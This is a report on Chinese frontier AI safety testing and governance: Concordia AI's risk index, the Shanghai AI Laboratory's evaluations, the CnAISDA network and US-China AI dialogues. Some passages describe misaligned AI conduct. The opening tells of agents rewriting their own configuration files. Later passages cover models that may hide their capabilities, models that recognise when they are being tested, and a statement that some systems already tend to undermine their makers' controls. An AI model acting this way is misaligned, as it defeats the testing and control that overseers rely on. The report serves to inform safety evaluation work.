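Some agents read posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrote their own configuration files. Unexpectedly, other agents that adopted one of these rewritten files became harder to trick, and the success rate of attacks fell by 3 to 20 percentage points. Liu and colleagues suspect that the forum was unusual, since 34 of its 100 most popular posts discussed safety. They tested only a few open models in this way.

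Version 1.5 is less useful for deciding what to do with a model. Its overview table omits the first report's column of zones, so it doesn't show whether the newer models crossed any lines. All 13 models had come out by the end of January 2026, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Concordia AI tests models separately on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which began with a report on the third quarter of 2025. The platform tracks models from 15 developers in four risk areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. A model's Capability Score reflects what it knows and can do in these areas. Its Safety Score reflects, depending on the area, how reliably it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaking or answers honestly. The Risk Index combines the two scores and is higher for models that are more capable or less safe.

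A very capable model with good safeguards can therefore have a lower index than a weaker model that answers any request. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families had consistently low indices in the first report and were the only families that always scored above 80 for resisting jailbreaks.

Over the year before that report, the highest index any model had reached rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. These figures depend on the riskiest model, not the average one, so a single careless release can raise them even while most developers improve. The loss-of-control figure is the hardest to interpret because Concordia AI uses honesty as an early warning. It reasons that a dishonest model may hide what it can do, but honesty is only indirect evidence of whether people could stop the model.

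In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July, and in August announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The increase is much larger than the earlier rises of 17% to 50% in a year. If version 2.0 changed the tests or the scoring, part of the increase comes from that change rather than from the models.

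### Where the tests agree

Both sets of tests give reason to worry about biology. Concordia AI found four models that beat human experts at troubleshooting biological procedures, and on one benchmark only 40% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests. These results fit the laboratory's reluctance to rule out the yellow zone. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found models that outperformed experts with doctorates at laboratory troubleshooting.

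Concordia AI and the laboratory also agree that safety is lagging behind capability. In Concordia AI's first report, reasoning models were far more capable than other models but only about as safe. On Zhou's graph, they would have moved along the capability axis but hardly at all along the safety axis.

The two Chinese organisations did not work independently, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework, and its staff contributed to the laboratory's first technical report. The two organisations also use some of the same public benchmarks, such as CyBench, a set of hacking exercises.

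The laboratory's results on cyberattacks look too reassuring. It put every model in the green zone in July 2025, and models consistently failed the tasks in its hacking exercises that needed long planning. UK AISI found that models began to complete expert-level cyber tasks the same year. Both findings could be right, since the two may have tested different models at different times. But the laboratory would also have got its result if it had failed to draw out the models' full abilities. Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which is a problem for everyone who runs such tests.

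### From testing to mutual recognition

Zhou now has influence over which tests become Chinese standards. On 20 March 2026, TC260, a committee that drafts many of China's technical standards for AI, announced a working group on AI safety chaired by Zhou. TC260 is under the Cyberspace Administration of China, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for exploring mutual recognition of test results between countries, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*. The 2025 Action Plan had also proposed this, but Zhou leads a group that can draft China's part of such an arrangement.

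China has to decide which test to offer before other countries can recognise one. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, where Zhou's vice-chair Wei Kai works, has its own benchmark. It added tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse in February 2026, but it has usually published results without naming the models, and its 2025 results covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. The laboratory's reports could be more useful to a foreign institute because they name every model and explain the methods.

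TC260's priorities for 2026 also include assessing "AI security capability maturity". *Anquan* means both "security" and "safety", so this could equally be translated as "AI safety capability maturity". The list of priorities gives no levels or criteria, but maturity models usually grade an organisation's procedures, such as whether it has a trained team and learns from incidents. Countries might find it easier to recognise each other's grades for companies than for AI models, because a company's procedures change more slowly than its products. However, a company with excellent procedures can still release an unsafe model.

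Others in China want comparable tests. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from a programme that Zeng Yi leads with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, puts coordinated safety evaluations first among its proposals. It assessed 24 countries and found most weaker in technical evaluation than in institutions, so many governments would have few test results of their own to offer in return.

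No foreign safety institute is known to have accepted the laboratory's results or repeated its tests. Tsinghua University's website lists the July 2025 report under Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) and describes it as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", but does not name any. UK AISI's findings on biology are similar but come from its own tests. The laboratory's first report used Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software, for some of its measurements of general ability, so British testers could probably rerun at least those easily.

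## The China AI Safety and Development Association and the institute network

A foreign safety institute that wanted to compare its tests with the Shanghai AI Laboratory's could, in principle, start with CnAISDA. The laboratory is a member, and CnAISDA's website describes its role as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar institutions abroad, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). A small group of scientists and officials who were well connected in Beijing had worked towards such a body since late 2023.

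### The people behind it

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) single out four people in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews. They include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, heads the university's AI college. At WAIC in 2024 he compared AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue advises China's cabinet and chaired the government advisory body whose 2021 ethical norms called for AI to stay under human control.

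Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, runs Tsinghua's centre for international security. She has been CnAISDA's main public advocate, though she did not appear on its website when Singer and colleagues wrote. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has been active at the United Nations and briefed the Security Council on AI in 2023.

They already knew many of their Western counterparts. In October 2023 Yao started the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin. The group has met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences' *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The Beijing meeting produced the red lines that Brian Tse presented in Seoul.

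The Shanghai meeting, just before WAIC 2025, ended with a statement called the Shanghai Consensus. Yao, Xue and Fu signed it, as did Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They asked frontier developers to give assurances that their systems are safe, and called for verifiable global red lines on AI behaviour and more investment in systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI noticed more urgency than in the group's earlier statements, which had mostly placed the risks in the future. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' controls.

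The London meeting took place from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to the Institute for AI Industry Research's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The participants warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some of the cyberattack capabilities of a state. They treated loss of control as a later challenge. Beijing may prefer this emphasis on misuse. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society judged that Chinese authorities were unlikely to take up proposals about loss of control but might take up joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse.

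The dialogues are separate from CnAISDA and do not bind any government. But Yao and Xue had negotiated joint texts with Western scientists before CnAISDA launched.

### Competing bids in 2024

Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The following June, at a conference in Beijing, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. In July the Communist Party adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The party did not specify which risks it meant, and the official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and international norms.

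Several groups then seemed to be bidding for the role. One started in Shanghai in July, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs, followed in September. Websites also appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide at the UN that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CnAISDA's Chinese name means the same thing, but neither his Beijing institute nor the Shanghai group became a member. Zeng is involved through his other employer, the Academy's Institute of Automation.

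Fu explained the choice of a network in Paris on 10 February 2025, the day before the launch. Many departments, institutions and companies in China already worked on AI safety, she said, and a network would let everyone take part (Center for International Security and Strategy, *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, 2025). Singer and colleagues add that the government avoided having to pick a winner. In the newsletter Geopolitechs, an author who attended several events around the summit suspected that the institutions had no agreed leader and that the government had not made up its mind. Given the months of rival bids, that seems at least as likely as Fu's explanation.

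CnAISDA launched on 11 February at an official side event of the Paris summit. More than 60 experts took part, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

### Eight members and no staff of its own

The founding institutions are:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
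- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Center for Information Industry Development
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology

Concordia AI is not a member of CnAISDA, although it works with several of the members. Tsinghua is the hub, and CnAISDA's address and phone number are both there. The most surprising member is the industry ministry's China Center for Information Industry Development, which coordinates more than 20 industry groups but had done little on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent industry's interests alongside those of the safety researchers.

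In June 2025, three researchers found no sign that CnAISDA had dedicated staff, research teams or a budget. The British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although several of its members did. That October, in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the same researchers still found no staff, budget or Chinese-language website.

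It is unclear whether CnAISDA has gained any of these since. In 2026 Paul Triolo, a technology analyst and another contributor to the Asia Society collection, argued that foreigners had been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. In his account, the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tests, while Tsinghua and Zeng's Beijing institute work out which risks to test for. But he thought China had still not combined these strengths into a trusted, independent evaluator. The laboratory trains its own models, so it would be judging its competitors. He also saw little public evidence that it could legally demand to see a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release.

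CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think this may be deliberate, emphasising safety for foreigners and development for officials at home, where balancing the two is a standard political formula. But the order may not have been chosen so carefully, since the organisers' English report on the Paris launch calls it the "China AI Development and Safety Association". The Chinese name also uses "network" instead of "association". The English word may have been meant to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

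### The Paris initiative

At the launch CnAISDA presented a six-point initiative, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese. In short, it proposes that:

1. The United Nations should be the central platform for consultations on governance, with safety institutes around the world playing an active role in discussing common risks and sharing best practices.
2. Countries should cooperate against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised crime.
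3. Scientists and governments should agree on risks and red lines, and set early-warning thresholds for systems that may threaten catastrophe or human survival.
4. Researchers, companies and governments should share more information on safety standards, regulation and technology.
5. Governments should support international research networks, expert panels on AI risk and the exchange of safety tools.
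6. Leading AI countries should help developing ones to govern AI, including through platforms for safety testing.

In its first point, CnAISDA proposed that governments consult at the UN, where every country has a seat, and that the institutes contribute expertise. This is different from applying to join the institute network, whose ten members choose their own joint work without most countries having a say. The phrase "safety institutes around the world" includes the British and American institutes, so CnAISDA was not proposing a rival group of testers. Singer and colleagues consider it significant that China was willing to discuss frontier AI outside the UN at all, because it usually prefers to work within the UN.

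Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, a guest of CnAISDA in Paris, would have reversed the priorities. He said that preventing loss of control depends more on the few countries with the most advanced technology, and he wanted a global network of safety institutes as the foundation for wider governance.

The first point also contains a more demanding idea, that the international community should be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. This is hard to reconcile with publishing a model's weights. In Paris, Fu disagreed with Bengio and defended open models, arguing that outsiders can find their flaws sooner. The third point is firmer in English, because the Chinese text calls for early warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds.

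### CnAISDA at WAIC

CnAISDA's first major public activity after Paris was the plenary on development and safety at WAIC 2025. Huo Fupeng, the official from China's economic planning agency, said at the plenary that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Fu, a former official, had already said this in Paris, but Concordia AI described Huo's statement as the first public confirmation by a serving official. Huo did not say which department gave the support or what it consisted of.

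Yu Xiaohui, the head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, also spoke, warning that people could misuse advanced AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. His academy evaluates models, advises the government and drafts standards, so his warning carries more weight than a visiting professor's would.

The most concrete result of the plenary was a revised set of company safety commitments. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed the first version in December 2024. The first five commitments are unchanged and cover safety teams, safety testing, data security, infrastructure security and transparency about models. In the sixth, which was originally about frontier safety research, companies now also promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to assess how people could abuse their systems in high-risk situations.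 It does not define those frontier risks and no longer mentions agents or robots. A new seventh commitment is to take part in international discussions of AI safety.

Concordia AI counted five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms company ZTE. None of them is a leading developer of frontier models. Concordia AI describes the five as joining the original 17, which would make 22, but AI Frontiers lists DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from the second round. If that is right, one of China's best-known AI developers has dropped out. The commitments' website also summarises 43 ways of carrying them out, but Concordia AI found these too generic to show what any one company does.

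The commitments resemble those that developers made at the Seoul summit, when they promised to publish thresholds for unacceptable risk. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments, and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed them around the time of the Paris summit. According to AI Frontiers, none of the three had fulfilled them by October 2025. Zhipu AI has since co-written a risk framework.

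CnAISDA's event at WAIC 2026 was smaller and closed to the public. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports that more than 70 people met on the evening of 18 July to discuss frontier AI and critical infrastructure. Yao opened with three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He argued that shared standards and repeatable tests would build trust. Xu Wei of Tsinghua presented safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a maturity model for AI safety, the kind of grading scheme that China's standards committee had made a priority for 2026. The participants then discussed mutual recognition of standards and what safety institutes should do.

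They included members of WAIC delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands, along with science officials from foreign embassies. The first four countries belong to the institute network, but the organisers did not name any foreign safety institute as a participant or report any agreement or joint project. Embassy science officers routinely attend events like this. Their presence shows that foreign governments want to know what CnAISDA is doing, but not that they are working with it.

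### Why China is outside the network

China was not among the countries that agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to develop a network of institutes. When the network first met in San Francisco that November, individual Chinese experts joined some meetings, but China had no official institute to send. DigiChina records the explanations observers were considering at the time. Chinese bureaucracy may have been too slow, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

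According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation in Paris saw the network as a Biden-era effort to standardise model testing within the West and create de facto rules that excluded China. The network is not entirely Western, since it includes Kenya and Singapore, but the American standards agency's later talk of countering authoritarian influence makes the delegation's suspicion easier to understand.

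American policy has also become less supportive of safety work in general. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The director of the American institute had resigned by then, and the Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025. Singer and colleagues saw little American interest in dealing with CnAISDA, partly because officials worried that technical cooperation could improve China's military capabilities.

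This is harder because the United States put one member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its Entity List in March 2025. The listing bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with the academy or transferring technology to it. Non-commercial contact remains legal, but AI Frontiers points out that the boundary is unclear for a technical subject like AI. An American tester who handed over evaluation software might violate the restriction.

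Doubts about CnAISDA's powers are a weaker reason for keeping it out of the network. Canada and France, which both belong to the network, also built their institutes as coalitions of existing organisations. A partner with no staff or testing role could contribute little by itself, but several of CnAISDA's members could do the technical work.

Other governments have more room than Washington to work with Chinese organisations. Singapore has tested models for weaknesses with the Beijing Academy, and the British institute has contacted Chinese organisations. After the Paris summit, some people speculated that China might move closer to Europe on AI, though Geopolitechs found that most were sceptical. Singer and colleagues thought China could partly fill the gap left by the United States if it found receptive partners. By mid-2026 no such coalition of safety institutes had emerged. The United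 States was still in the network, and CnAISDA had no publicly known joint testing project with any of the network's members.

Zeng and Xue have meanwhile looked for partners as individuals. In 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge launched a research network on AI development and governance called AIR Net (2025). The Institute for AI International Governance (2026) reported that Zeng and Xue spoke on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026 at an event on existential risk organised by Senator Bernie Sanders, where the speakers called for more international cooperation. Sanders could give them an audience in Washington, but he does not run the American institute.

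### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have since begun talking directly. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Xiao Qian of Tsinghua in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), the Chinese version of an article for *Foreign Policy*. The previous official talks took place two years earlier, under Joe Biden.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the discussion did not include export controls on chips, which China badly wants loosened. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue had taken place. The same day, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The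 U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that Trump's summit with Xi in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement.

By November, Bessent was promising a broader dialogue that would include sharing methods for testing models and a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

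This channel bypasses both WAIC and the institute network. A treasury secretary and a vice premier opened it, and an alert line can work without either side recognising the other's safety tests. Sharing test methods, however, requires testers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the obvious candidate on the American side, but Beijing would have to decide which of its institutions to send, a choice it avoided when it backed a network.

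### A seat at the table or influence at home

DigiChina saw CnAISDA from the start as a sign that China wanted "a seat at the international AI safety table". Singer and colleagues largely agree. They believe that CnAISDA's founders are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government backed them mainly to take part in global discussions. The English-only website supports this reading, since an organisation trying to change how Chinese companies behave would presumably address them in Chinese.

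The evidence that CnAISDA has influenced China's leaders is suggestive at best. The official summary of an April 2025 Politburo study session on AI warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues thought this might reflect the group's influence, but Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo, came from Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of CnAISDA. Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety at WAIC 2026 groundbreaking, yet it is still unclear who in the Chinese government is responsible for AI safety. He and Samm Sacks discussed the candidates on the Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026): the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and a body that does not exist yet.

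Some Western observers are more confident. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." China Media Project warns against assuming that the two sides' views are converging. What Graylin heard in Shanghai in 2026 supports that warning. His contacts said regulators still focused on controlling information and AI companies mostly treated safety as complying with the rules.

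If so, changing the rules is the best way to change what the companies do. Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai, who both appeared on CnAISDA's website in 2025, now lead the working group on AI safety standards. This is the best evidence that CnAISDA's members have influence in China, although both men run or represent powerful institutions and might well have got the posts without CnAISDA.
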